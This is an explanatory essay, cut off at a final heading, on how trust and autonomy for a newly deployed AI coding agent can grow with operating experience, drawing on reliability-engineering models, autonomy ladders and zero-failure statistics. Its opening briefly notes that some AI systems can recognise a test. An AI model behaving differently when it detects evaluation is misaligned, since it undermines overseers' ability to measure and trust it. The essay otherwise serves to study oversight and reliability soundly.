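# How trust in a newly deployed AI system should grow with operating experience

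## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

An organisation that deploys a new AI system has to decide how much the system may do without a person checking, and how that permission should change with experience. Tests before release reveal some of the system's faults, but others appear only in use, so the organisation has to decide while it still has little operating experience. Much of the mathematics for such decisions comes from reliability engineering, the study of how often and when products fail. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, traces the field's methods to nineteenth-century insurers who needed to work out what to charge. These methods fit AI systems less well in a few respects, because developers update the systems often, attackers probe them, and some systems can recognise a test.

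Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the field in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard definition of an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a workable one: an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Suppose a software company has used an AI coding agent for a month. The agent writes changes to the company's own programs, and a person approves each change before it takes effect. Nobody has seen a serious error, and the approvals take working time and have begun to feel like a formality. Should the company stop approving every change?

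Whether its staff now trust the agent is a separate question from whether they have good grounds to. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people rely on machines, Lee and See defined trust as the expectation that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. They treated trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour that may follow from it. They called trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's abilities, distrust falls short of them, and both cause problems. In a case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have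 helped them.

People tend to trust a system more as they become familiar with it, whether or not the evidence supports that trust. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40% among people who have used it for 750 sessions. The experienced users may well be right to trust it more, but the increase itself is not evidence that they are.

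The company's month of approvals is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it records the agent and the approver working together. If the approver sent back 30 changes, some of them might have done serious damage without review, and the company should count those before it removes the approver. The approver may instead have stopped reading the changes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command that the experimenters had planted among their approval prompts. A month with no known incidents can therefore mean that the agent made no serious error, that the approver caught the errors, or that errors went through and nobody has noticed yet.

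### Failures, exposure and the mix of work

"No serious error" means little until someone has defined a serious error. A failure is an event, defined in advance, in which the system does something it must not do or fails to do something it must. The definition has to come first because people who judge an awkward incident afterwards are tempted to decide that it was not serious. NIST leaves the definition to the reliability engineer and the customer. For the coding agent, the company might define a failure as any change that breaks the product for customers, destroys data or exposes a password.

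A definition of failure has to cover more than bad results. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) include unacceptable conduct, such as an action outside the agent's permissions, even when the output is correct. They also count a system as successful when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the matter to a person. Under that rule, a coding agent that stops and asks has not failed, although a benchmark would probably mark the task as incomplete.

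Engineers distinguish failures from faults. A fault is the defect that causes a failure. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, located it in the program's instructions, which somebody must change to prevent the same failure from recurring. One fault can cause many failures, or none if nobody triggers it. An AI model often has no faulty line of code, and the repair may be to retrain the model or narrow its permissions.

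Exposure is the amount of use over which people count failures, and the failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure. Suppose two teams each run a coding agent for a month. The first team records two serious failures in 100 changes, and the second records six in 3,000. The rates are 20 and 2 failures per 1,000 changes, so the second agent failed one-tenth as often per change, despite having three times as many failures. Without the number of changes, nobody could tell which agent was more reliable, or whether either was reliable at all. Even a count of zero is uninformative without exposure, since an agent that has done nothing also has no failures.

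The same reversal appears in real data. Pan and colleagues examined 479 occasions on which driverless cars from four companies dropped out of autonomous mode on Californian roads. They found that the companies would rank differently by cumulative count than by rate per mile.

The choice of unit affects the measured failure rate. Musa and Ackerman used the processor time a program consumes, because software fails only when it runs. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) suggests miles for driverless cars and the number of calls for an algorithm inside a larger product. Possible units for agents include tasks, hours of running and tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as one command or one web request). If an agent starts splitting the same work into twice as many tool calls, its failure rate per call halves, but it is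 no safer. A unit based on the work people want done, such as completed changes, is harder to distort in this way.

The rate also depends on what the exposure consisted of. The operational profile is the mix of situations and demands that a system meets in use, together with how often each of them comes up. Say that the second team's agent fails on one in 1,000 routine edits and on one in 20 changes to the database, and that database changes make up 20 of every 1,000. The expected number of failures per 1,000 changes is then

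$$980 \times \tfrac{1}{1000} + 20 \times \tfrac{1}{20} \approx 2.$$

The team is pleased with the agent and gives it more of the hard work, so database changes rise to 200 in every 1,000. The same sum now gives 0.8 + 10, or about 11 failures per 1,000. The failure rate has risen more than fivefold, although the agent has not changed. These figures are invented, but the pattern is common. People who trust a system more tend to give it different work, even though their trust is based on how it handled the old work.

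### Capability and reliability

Most AI benchmarks measure capability, which is average success on a set of tasks. Reliability is dependable performance over a stated period of use. Engineers quantify it as the probability that a system runs without failure for a given amount of exposure under given conditions. According to Hong and colleagues, a reliability statement must specify what counts as a failure, how much time or use it covers, and in what environment.

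If the failure rate $\lambda$ is constant and failures occur independently of one another, the probability of getting through an exposure of $t$ without a failure is

$$R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

In its original job, the second team's agent had a serious failure rate of 2 per 1,000 changes, which is a capability score of 99.8%. At that rate, it has about an 82% chance of making 100 changes without a serious failure, and about a 14% chance of making 1,000. Whether that is good enough depends on how long the company wants the agent to run and how much harm a failure would do, neither of which is included in the score.

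An average also leaves out other aspects of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divided reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failure and limits on the harm that failures do. They measured consistency by running each task several times and computing $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. The result is 1 for a task that always ends the same way and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. An agent that always succeeds on 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 20 would score 80% on a benchmark, as would an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task. But the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.36. A manager can learn which 20 tasks to keep away from the first agent, whereas the second may fail on any task, and its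 chance of doing the same task correctly five times in a row is only about a third.

An average also hides severity, since a badly formatted file and a deleted database each count as one failed task. Rabanser and colleagues left their safety measure out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1% would still get a good average. For conventional software, Musa and Ackerman had already sorted failures into severity classes, each with its own failure rate. The coding company needs at least two classes. If serious failures are rare to begin with, a month without one may provide little evidence about their rate.

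Capability still matters, because a system that cannot do a task will not do it dependably. But progress in capability does not guarantee progress in reliability, or vice versa. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They also noted that a system with modest capability can be very reliable within its limits.

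### Why software does not age

The failure rate of many manufactured products follows a similar pattern as they age. It starts high and drops quickly, over several weeks to a few months according to NIST, as units with manufacturing defects break down. It then stays roughly constant for most of the product's useful life and climbs again as materials wear out. Engineers call this pattern the bathtub curve because a plot of the rate against age looks like the cross-section of a bathtub. The excess failures soon after a product enters service are called early-life failures or, in an older term that NIST also uses, infant mortality.

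The coding company's month is only partly analogous to a product coming through its infancy and reaching the flat part of the curve. Software has no materials to wear out, and every copy of a release is the same, so there are no weak units to weed out either. Musa and Ackerman modelled the failure rate as constant while the software and its operational profile stay the same, and gave the example of a program permanently installed in a computer terminal. A language model may respond differently to the same request on two occasions, but its average failure rate can still be constant.

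So the rate changes only when something else does. Engineers may alter the software, for better or worse. Users may give it different work, as in the database example. Its surroundings may also change. Pan and colleagues mention that a model that worked well the day before can make mistakes when a tool starts to expect its input in a new format or when somebody updates a collection of reference documents. Agents that keep notes from one task to the next can also drift without any new release.

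New software often fails more in its first weeks because users reach situations that the testers never tried. The failure rate then falls because engineers repair the faults that these failures expose, or because users learn to avoid them. The fall that comes from finding and removing faults is called reliability growth. Musa and Ackerman gave two formulas for it, and they expected reliability in the field to improve with time only if somebody corrects the software as it fails.

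If the company's agent ran the same model with the same instructions on the same kind of work all month, it was as reliable on the last day as on the first, but the company knew more about it. That knowledge can be a good reason to allow the agent to do more, but it is a different reason from improvement. The two also conflict, because knowledge builds up fastest when the system stays the same, while improving the system requires changes that each make some of the old record out of date. Pan and colleagues say that the evidence for a reliability claim expires when the model, its documents or its tools change. That is a strict rule for products that are updated every few weeks, and working out how much of an old record still applies after an update is one of the harder problems in the field.

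### A ladder of autonomy levels

An autonomy level is how much a system may do without a person approving or watching each action. Four levels are enough for most decisions like the coding company's.

| Step | What the agent does | What a person does | How a failure comes to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggest | Proposes a change | Carries it out or ignores it | The person notices while doing the work |
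| Act after approval | Makes the change once a person agrees | Reads each change beforehand | The approver refuses it, or damage appears later |
| Act with later review | Makes the change at once | Reads the changes afterwards | The reviewer finds it after it has taken effect |
| Act unattended | Makes the change at once | Responds to alarms and complaints | An alarm goes off or somebody complains |

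The last column matters as much as the others. The company's agent now acts after approval, and "stop approving each change" could mean either of the two steps below that in the table, later review or running unattended. Under later review the company still looks at every change, so it keeps learning the failure rate, but some failures do harm before anybody sees them. Later review is also of little use for actions that nobody can undo. If the agent runs unattended, the company learns mainly about the failures that are obvious without a review.

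Published scales of autonomy define its levels differently. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea machines, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has five levels, numbered from zero. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also has five, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The name "approver" can mislead, because it refers to the second-highest level of autonomy, at which the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An agent that must ask before every action, like the coding company's, has low autonomy on this scale.

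Feng and colleagues also argued that autonomy is a choice for the developer, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user at every step, or let an agent that can only call a calculator run unsupervised. The developer can also allow an agent more autonomy in some parts of its work than in others. With the invented figures for the second team's original workload, a person who approved only the database changes would read 20 changes in every 1,000, and those 20 would contain about half of the expected failures.

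## Reliability growth models and early-life failures

When engineers repair a fault, the failure rate falls by the amount that fault contributed. Suppose three faults in the coding company's set-up cause serious failures at rates of 10, 1 and 0.1 per 1,000 changes, or 11.1 in total. The largest takes 100 changes on average to cause its first failure, and repairing it lowers the total rate to 1.1. The middle one takes about 1,000 changes, and repairing it lowers the rate to 0.1. The smallest takes about 10,000. Most of the improvement therefore comes early, from a fault the company was very unlikely to miss, and each later gain is smaller and takes longer.

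The US military calls this cycle test, analyse and fix. *Reliability Growth Models* (2015), a chapter by a National Research Council panel that advised the US Department of Defense, describes reliability as growing in steps when designers make changes, with larger gains in earlier tests. The order and timing of faults are random, so the exact path of growth is too. A reliability growth model replaces the irregular steps with a smooth curve. Engineers fit the curve to the failures so far to estimate the current failure rate, and may extend it to forecast later rates.

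### The power law

In 1964 Duane, who was following test programmes for aircraft accessories, noticed a regularity in the number of failures. When he plotted it against total test time, with both axes logarithmic, the points fell roughly on a straight line. Crow later put this pattern into statistical form, and engineers call the result the Crow-AMSAA model, after the US Army agency that developed it. The expected number of failures by exposure $t$ is

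$$N(t) = \lambda t^{\beta}.$$

In this formula $\lambda$ is only a scale constant, although the same letter often stands for a constant failure rate. The failure rate at exposure $t$ is the slope of the curve:

$$r(t) = \lambda \beta t^{\beta - 1} = \beta \, \frac{N(t)}{t}.$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the rate is constant. Below 1 the system is improving, and above 1 it is getting worse.

Suppose an agent has 40 failures in its first 1,000 hours and $\beta$ is 0.5. Its average rate so far is 40 per 1,000 hours, but its current rate is only 20, because failures were more frequent in the early hours. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the failure count grows with the square root of exposure. By 4,000 hours the count is 80 and the rate is 0.5 × 80 / 4,000, or 10 per 1,000 hours. So the rate halves only when total exposure quadruples, and in that time the company has 40 more failures and must repair their causes.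 The next halving comes at 16,000 hours. In general, each halving multiplies the exposure by $2^{1/(1-\beta)}$, which is about ten when $\beta$ is 0.7.

The model is mainly used to estimate the current version's reliability when most of the failure record comes from earlier versions. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a documentation page for reliability software, works through the example of a prototype that failed 22 times in 620 hours while its designers were changing it. A plain average gives 28 hours between failures, while the fitted curve, with a $\beta$ of about 0.61, gives 46 hours at the end of the test. The second estimate is much higher because it accounts for recent improvement, so it is valid only if the prototype did improve.

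Reliability stops growing when repairs stop. As ReliaSoft explains, if nobody improves the system after the test, failures should continue at the constant rate reached by then. The growth curve still predicts a lower failure rate with every hour of use, so a company that stopped changing its agent in March cannot use it to estimate the failure rate in June. The National Research Council similarly criticized the curve for showing continuous improvement during testing, even while nobody is changing the design. It also noted that the curve is physically unrealistic near the start, where the formula gives an infinite failure rate for a system whose reliability is growing.

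### Models that count faults

Several models designed for software are based on faults, which do not appear in the power law. These models differ in their assumptions about the number of faults and the size of each, meaning how often it causes failures.

Jelinski and Moranda's model, from 1972, is the simplest. A program begins with a fixed but unknown number of faults, $N$, all of the same size, and every repair is perfect. After $n$ repairs the failure rate is

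$$r = \varphi (N - n),$$

where $\varphi$ is the contribution of one fault. If $N$ is 100, the first repair lowers the rate by 1% of its starting value, and so does the last. *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model*, a paper on fitting this model to data, defends it as a way to get some basic ideas about a program's reliability, while warning that conclusions drawn from it have limited application.

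Goel and Okumoto's model of 1979 keeps the equal faults but treats their number as an average, $a$. The expected number of failures and the failure rate are

$$N(t) = a(1 - e^{-bt}), \qquad r(t) = ab\,e^{-bt},$$

where $b$ measures how quickly each fault comes to light. The number of failures levels off at $a$, and the rate falls exponentially towards zero.

Musa and Okumoto, in 1984, let each failure and its repair reduce the rate by the same percentage instead of the same amount:

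$$r(t) = r_0 e^{-\theta N(t)}, \qquad N(t) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln(1 + r_0 \theta t).$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting rate, and a $\theta$ of 0.04 means that each repair removes about 4% of the remaining rate. Early repairs lower the rate more than late ones, as if the largest faults were found first. The model sets no upper limit on the number of failures. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, accepted that no real program contains infinitely many failures. But programmers rewrite code before they have found every fault in it, so the assumption may be harmless during a product's useful life.

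The limited evidence on fault sizes suggests that they are unequal. *Software reliability* reports an experiment that ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs. The failure rates of individual errors varied widely, and the report concluded that this invalidated many of the popular models. The logarithm of the software's failure rate fell almost linearly as the number of corrected errors rose, as in Musa and Okumoto's formula.

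The choice of model matters more than one might expect. Take the same agent, with 40 failures in 1,000 hours and a current rate of 20 per 1,000 hours. Three of the curves can match both numbers exactly, and they then give these forecasts, on the assumption that repairs continue:

| Model | Number of faults | Size of faults | Failures expected between hours 1,000 and 10,000 | Failures per 1,000 hours at hour 10,000 |
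| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power law, β = 0.5 | Not specified, and no limit on failures | Not specified | 86 | 6.3 |
| Musa-Okumoto | No limit | Early ones larger | 53 | 2.4 |
| Goel-Okumoto | About 56 | All equal | 16 | 0.00025 |

Jelinski and Moranda's model with 56 faults gives practically the same forecast as Goel and Okumoto's. The highest and lowest rates in the last column differ by a factor of more than 25,000. The timing of the first 40 failures would not show which curve is right, because the three curves predict 20, 17 and 15 failures by hour 250, and chance alone easily produces differences of that size.

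### Faults too small to find

The best-known data on the sizes of faults come from Adams, who in 1984 analysed the faults that customers had met in IBM's mainframe software. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny but one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had that information because it charged customers by machine usage. Jones complains that most other data sets list reported faults without the number of users or hours of use.

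Adams found that many faults each caused failures very rarely. He also found that most of the benefit of installing repairs in advance came from fixing a relatively small number of faults that caused failures often and were discovered early in the software's life. For most of the faults found after hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical customer would do better to wait until a fault caused a problem than to install the repair as a precaution, partly because repairs introduce errors of their own.

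In *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball re-examined Adams's tables, which they believed he had misdescribed, and found that the faults' failure rates spanned several orders of magnitude. Towards the lower end, the number of faults with a given rate was roughly proportional to one over that rate, so each tenfold band of rates held about the same number of faults.

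In a hypothetical program with 50 faults, early repairs reduce the failure rate far more than later ones. Ten of the faults each cause 0.1 failures per hour, ten cause 0.01, and so on down to ten that cause 0.00001. At first the program fails about 1,100 times per 1,000 hours. After 1,000 hours of use with perfect repairs, engineers can expect to have removed 27 faults, which lowers the rate to 4.7 failures per 1,000 hours. Over the next 9,000 hours they remove about ten more, which lowers it to roughly 0.5. Those ten repairs take nine times as long as the first 27 and prevent about four failures per 1,000 hours, while the first 27 prevent more than 1,100. Removing all of the roughly 13 remaining faults would prevent only one failure every 2,200 hours.

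In this example, ten times the exposure cuts the failure rate to about a tenth. Brady and colleagues showed that large systems should generally behave like this, with a failure rate of about $k/t$ for some constant $k$, even though the chance that any single fault survives falls exponentially. Musa and Okumoto's formula gives the same result once $t$ is large. The expected time between failures then grows only in proportion to the time spent testing. It is an accepted rule that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing before anyone can expect 10,000 hours between failures. Brady and colleagues argued that this is the best case and that the time between failures will usually be shorter.

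They also observed that a team's debugging soon reaches diminishing returns, and that the next tester to receive the software often finds important faults quickly. The second tester uses it differently, so faults that were very rare for the first team may become common. Similarly, a coding agent that has become dependable in one department could soon reveal important faults when its owners lend it to another.

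### A bound that does not need the sizes of the faults

Nobody knows the sizes of undiscovered faults, so Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, asked how high the failure rate could be in the worst case. They assumed that removing one fault does not affect the others, that the pattern of use stays the same so that each fault keeps a constant failure rate, and that engineers find and correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure.

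Consider a single fault that causes failures at rate $r_i$. The chance that it has caused none by exposure $T$, and so is still in the system, is $e^{-r_i T}$. Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is its rate multiplied by its chance of survival:

$$r_i e^{-r_i T}.$$

A very large fault contributes little because it has almost certainly gone. A very small one contributes little because it hardly ever does anything. To find the worst size in between, differentiate with respect to $r_i$ and set the result to zero:

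$$e^{-r_i T}(1 - r_i T) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{T}.$$

The most troublesome fault after 1,000 hours is therefore one that causes a failure every 1,000 hours on average. Putting $r_i = 1/T$ back into the expression gives a contribution of $1/(eT)$, where $e$ is about 2.718, and no fault of any size can contribute more. With $N$ faults at the start, the expected failure rate of the whole system obeys

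$$r(T) \le \frac{N}{eT}.$$

For 100 faults and 1,000 hours, the limit is 100 / 2,718, or about 0.037 failures per hour, which is one every 27 hours. After 10,000 hours, it is one every 272 hours. Lowering the limit to one failure every 1,000 hours would take almost 37,000 hours of use and repair. These limits are averages over possible chance outcomes, so an unlucky system can fail more often than this.

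The bound equals the true expected rate only if every fault has the worst size for that moment. Bishop and Bloomfield calculated that the bound is about four times the expected rate if fault sizes are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude. The invented program with 50 faults has such a spread, and its bound at 1,000 hours is 18 failures per 1,000 hours, compared with an expected 4.7. Bishop and Bloomfield later derived a less pessimistic limit in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*. This limit relies on research suggesting that fault sizes follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale.

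Some departures from the assumptions raise the limit only temporarily. If a repair introduces a new fault, operating time has to be counted afresh for that fault alone, so its effect on the limit fades with further use. When the pattern of use changes, the limit jumps because the system has no experience with the new work, and then it declines again. Poor diagnosis is more serious, because if a fault has to cause $d$ failures before anyone corrects it, the limit becomes $d$ times as high. For an AI developer who needs three attempts to train away an unwanted behavior, the limit would rise from one failure every 27 hours to one every nine.

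Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with experimental and industrial records. In an experiment with three versions of a program that contained 31 distinct faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the bound required. One fell far short because of a faulty correction. On two older sets of software data, the bound failed at times in the short term but agreed reasonably well with the long-term trend. Telephone exchanges sometimes did more than ten times better than the bound, and their reliability seemed to dip when operators installed new ones. These tests were easier than a real forecast because Bishop and Bloomfield knew how many faults had already turned up, and they either used that number or raised it by half.

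Applying the bound to a new system requires an estimate of $N$ in advance. For conventional software, Bishop and Bloomfield suggested estimating it from the amount of code. It is unclear how to estimate $N$ for a trained model, whose failures may not come from separate, countable defects. Bishop and Bloomfield also considered a program with infinitely many infinitely small faults, an extreme case that may be relevant here. Its failure rate would stay the same no matter how long it was tested and repaired.

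### When the rate falls but nothing has improved

In all of these models, the failure rate falls because of repairs, but it can also fall without them. Suppose a vendor installs the same agent at 1,000 customers, who give it different tools and work. The agent fails at a rate of 0.1 a day in half of these deployments and 0.001 a day in the other half. Nobody repairs anything, and each customer permanently withdraws the agent after its first failure.

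On the first day the pooled rate is the average of the two, 0.0505 per deployment per day. By day 30 only about 25 of the 500 bad deployments are left, since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, along with about 485 of the good ones. The pooled rate among the survivors is

$$\frac{25 \times 0.1 + 485 \times 0.001}{510} \approx 0.0058.$$

The overall failure rate has fallen almost ninefold in a month, although no deployment became more reliable. On a chart, this would look like early-life failures followed by maturity. Differences between the places where people install a program can have the same effect as weak units, even though the copies are identical.

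The vendor can tell the difference by starting a new group of customers in the second month. If the agent has improved, the new group will start with a lower failure rate than the first group did. If the bad deployments have merely dropped out, the new group will start at 0.0505 again, and a promised rate of 0.0058 would be far too low.

A cumulative average can also make a system appear to be improving when its failure rate is constant. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, describes systems with a short period of early failures followed by a long one with a constant rate, and recommends separating the two before drawing conclusions about growth. Suppose a system fails 40 times in its first 1,000 hours and then settles at a steady 10 failures per 1,000 hours. Its cumulative average falls to 25 per 1,000 hours after 2,000 hours of use and to 13 after 10,000, even though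 the failure rate has not changed since the first 1,000 hours.

Engineers can also wrongly conclude that a machine has become worse. The National Research Council pointed out that if they test a machine in the cold, repair its faults and then test it in the heat, it may fail more often than before despite having fewer faults.

### How well the models have predicted

Wood tried growth models on four software releases at Tandem, whose business customers expected its computers to be available continuously. Each week the testers recorded how many serious defects they had found and how many hours of processor time they had used. Wood fitted Goel and Okumoto's curve, subtracted the defects already found from the predicted total, and compared the remainder with the number found in the first year after release. The published figures are scaled for confidentiality.

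| Release | Defects found in testing | Further defects predicted | Further defects found within a year of release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 combined | 181 | 33 | 28 |

Three of the four forecasts are very close. The model predicted eight times too many defects for Release 2, but this was a preliminary version that very few customers used, so the small number of defects found may reflect how little use it got. Release 3 was much the same software with some additions. When Wood used a version of the model that allows for new code to analyse the two releases together, the forecast was good.

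The accuracy is partly due to these adjustments. Wood used the special version for Releases 2 and 3, counted extra testing hours for Release 4, and admitted that no single method had worked throughout. According to the report, the need for these changes was evident during testing, before the field results came in. But the report also describes the combined analysis as a response to the Release 2 miss, so hindsight may have played some part.

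There are several other reasons to be cautious about these models. Their estimates stabilized only after about 60% of the testing, and their 90% confidence intervals were often wider than twice the number of defects predicted to remain. The predictions also depended heavily on how exposure was measured. With calendar time instead of processor time, the model produced no estimate for Release 4 until week 15, when it predicted 457 total defects. By week 19 that prediction had fallen to 85. With processor time, the model predicted 52, and the true figure was about 51. The choice of curve affected the predictions too. For Release 1, which had 134 defects in all, the nine models' final predictions ranged from 102 to 462.

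Even with a perfect forecast of the number of remaining defects, an operator would not know how often the system will fail, because a few of those defects might cause nearly all the failures. Wood forecast the number of defects because hours of testing are so hard to convert into hours of real use. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a message to a mailing list, Jones (2025) reported reading many papers on software reliability without finding one that compared the predicted time to the next fault with the actual time, and asked whether other people knew of any. The message is not a systematic review, but it fits with how few such comparisons are in circulation.

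Wood and the National Research Council both listed what growth models assume and where practice departs from it.

| Assumption | Software testing at Tandem | US defence testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers repair faults at once | They take time, though leaving out repeat reports partly corrects for this | Repairs often wait until a test phase ends, and some faults never get one because of cost or feasibility |
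| Repairs add no faults | They do add some, and retesting is usually less thorough than the original tests | Corrections to software sometimes add defects, so reliability does not rise steadily |
| Nothing else changes | New code arrives throughout testing | New functions, or changes to a connected system, can lower reliability |
| One hour of testing is as good as another | Some tests put more stress on the software, and repeated tests find less | Time on test is often a poor guide to reliability |
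| Tests resemble real use | Customers' systems are too varied, and sometimes too large, to reproduce | Laboratory tests can show much longer times between failures than later field tests |
| Faults cause failures independently | Reasonable, except where some code has had too little earlier testing | Some models require it |

Wood added another assumption, that only the product's own testers report defects, which did not hold at Tandem because several groups were using the software at once. For AI systems, the assumption that tests resemble real use is probably among the weakest. Hong and colleagues attribute many of these systems' prediction errors to operating conditions that differ from the training data.

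The National Research Council accepted using the models to plan how much testing a new system will need, when little else is known. It also accepted using them to track the reliability reached so far, if somebody checks the assumptions, though it doubted that they did better than ordinary curve fitting. It did not support using them to forecast future reliability without thorough validation, which it expected would regularly show that they cannot predict beyond the very near future. The council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015), another chapter of the same report, was more critical, giving the models "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of programs still in development. The panel preferred predictions based on measurable features of the code, such as its complexity and how much of it has recently changed.

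Researchers have since fitted growth curves to records of driverless cars and to a classifier that they retrained, but fitting past failures well is much easier than forecasting future ones. A company deciding whether to let its agent run unattended needs a forecast of how the agent will behave over the coming months, possibly on different work, and the panel would not endorse growth curves for that purpose. It is safer for the company to use the curve only to estimate the present failure rate, and then leave the agent unchanged for a while to see whether the estimate holds.

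## What a run without failures proves, and how far it justifies expansion

Suppose the coding company does leave its agent unchanged, and the agent then makes 1,000 changes without a serious failure. The company should not conclude that the agent's failure rate is zero, because an agent that fails once in 10,000 changes would probably have produced the same record, and even one that fails twice in 1,000 might have. It is more useful to ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean record would be hard to explain as luck.

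### The rule of three

If every change independently has a probability $p$ of failing, the chance of $n$ changes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the company makes 1,000 changes without a failure, the 95% upper bound is 3 failures per 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

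The bound means that an agent with a failure rate above 3 per 1,000 would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this record. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below 3 per 1,000, and the difference matters when a developer tries many versions. If 20 versions all fail at a rate of 3 per 1,000, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will complete 1,000 changes without a failure, and the developer may well release that one.

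The bound also covers only failures that somebody would have noticed. Anthropic's testers refused the planted command 13.6% of the time. If the company's reviewers caught serious failures at that rate and the rest went unnoticed, the bound would be 3 / 136, or about 22 per 1,000.

The rule's best-known application is to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. The answer is 3 divided by the rate per mile, $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

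Checking the rate of a more common event takes less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car's injury rate is no higher. But Google's cars had already been in two crashes that injured someone, and even one failure raises the number of miles required. With one failure, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, so one death would raise the 275 million miles to about 435 million. Measuring a rate takes even more driving than showing that it lies below a limit. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

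### The chance of another clean run

The company mainly wants to know what the agent will do next. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) answered that question with Bayesian inference. This method starts with how plausible each possible failure rate was before the test (the prior) and uses the test results to calculate how plausible each rate is afterwards (the posterior).

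An observer who begins in near ignorance might treat every failure rate $\lambda$ as equally plausible. After a time $t_0$ without failures, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to $e^{-\lambda t_0}$, the chance that a system with that rate would have lasted so long. The chance of surviving a further time $t$ is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over those rates, which comes to

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

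When $t$ equals $t_0$, this is one half. So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. It has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, and the chance stays at 95% or above for only the next 53 hours, one-nineteenth of the record.

This is a serious problem for systems that must hardly ever fail. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours from an airliner's critical systems. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system's reliability must watch it run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds that it will run for another billion without failing. Littlewood and Strigini also considered someone who wants even odds of a million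 hours without failure but is willing to test for only 1,000. That person essentially has to believe before the test begins that the system will run for a million hours without failing.

Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testers would wait to see a single failure. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Ten thousand copies running at once would shorten the wait to 114 years. Growth models did not help much. When Butler and Finelli extended a growth curve from six experimental programs down to the required failure rate, they estimated that finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

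Their calculations are more favorable for a system that acts rarely in service but runs quickly in a test, because the length of the test depends on how many inputs the system receives in service. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes 1.3 years. An agent that makes one important decision a day might be testable this way, provided that the tests resemble its real work and something can judge its answers equally fast.

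In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought their basic message still held after two decades. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt about such tests was whether the simulation and the program that checked the results could be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit on the reliability that anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and on the other evidence about it. Most of their readers' systems would have had some such evidence.

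### Combining a clean record with earlier evidence

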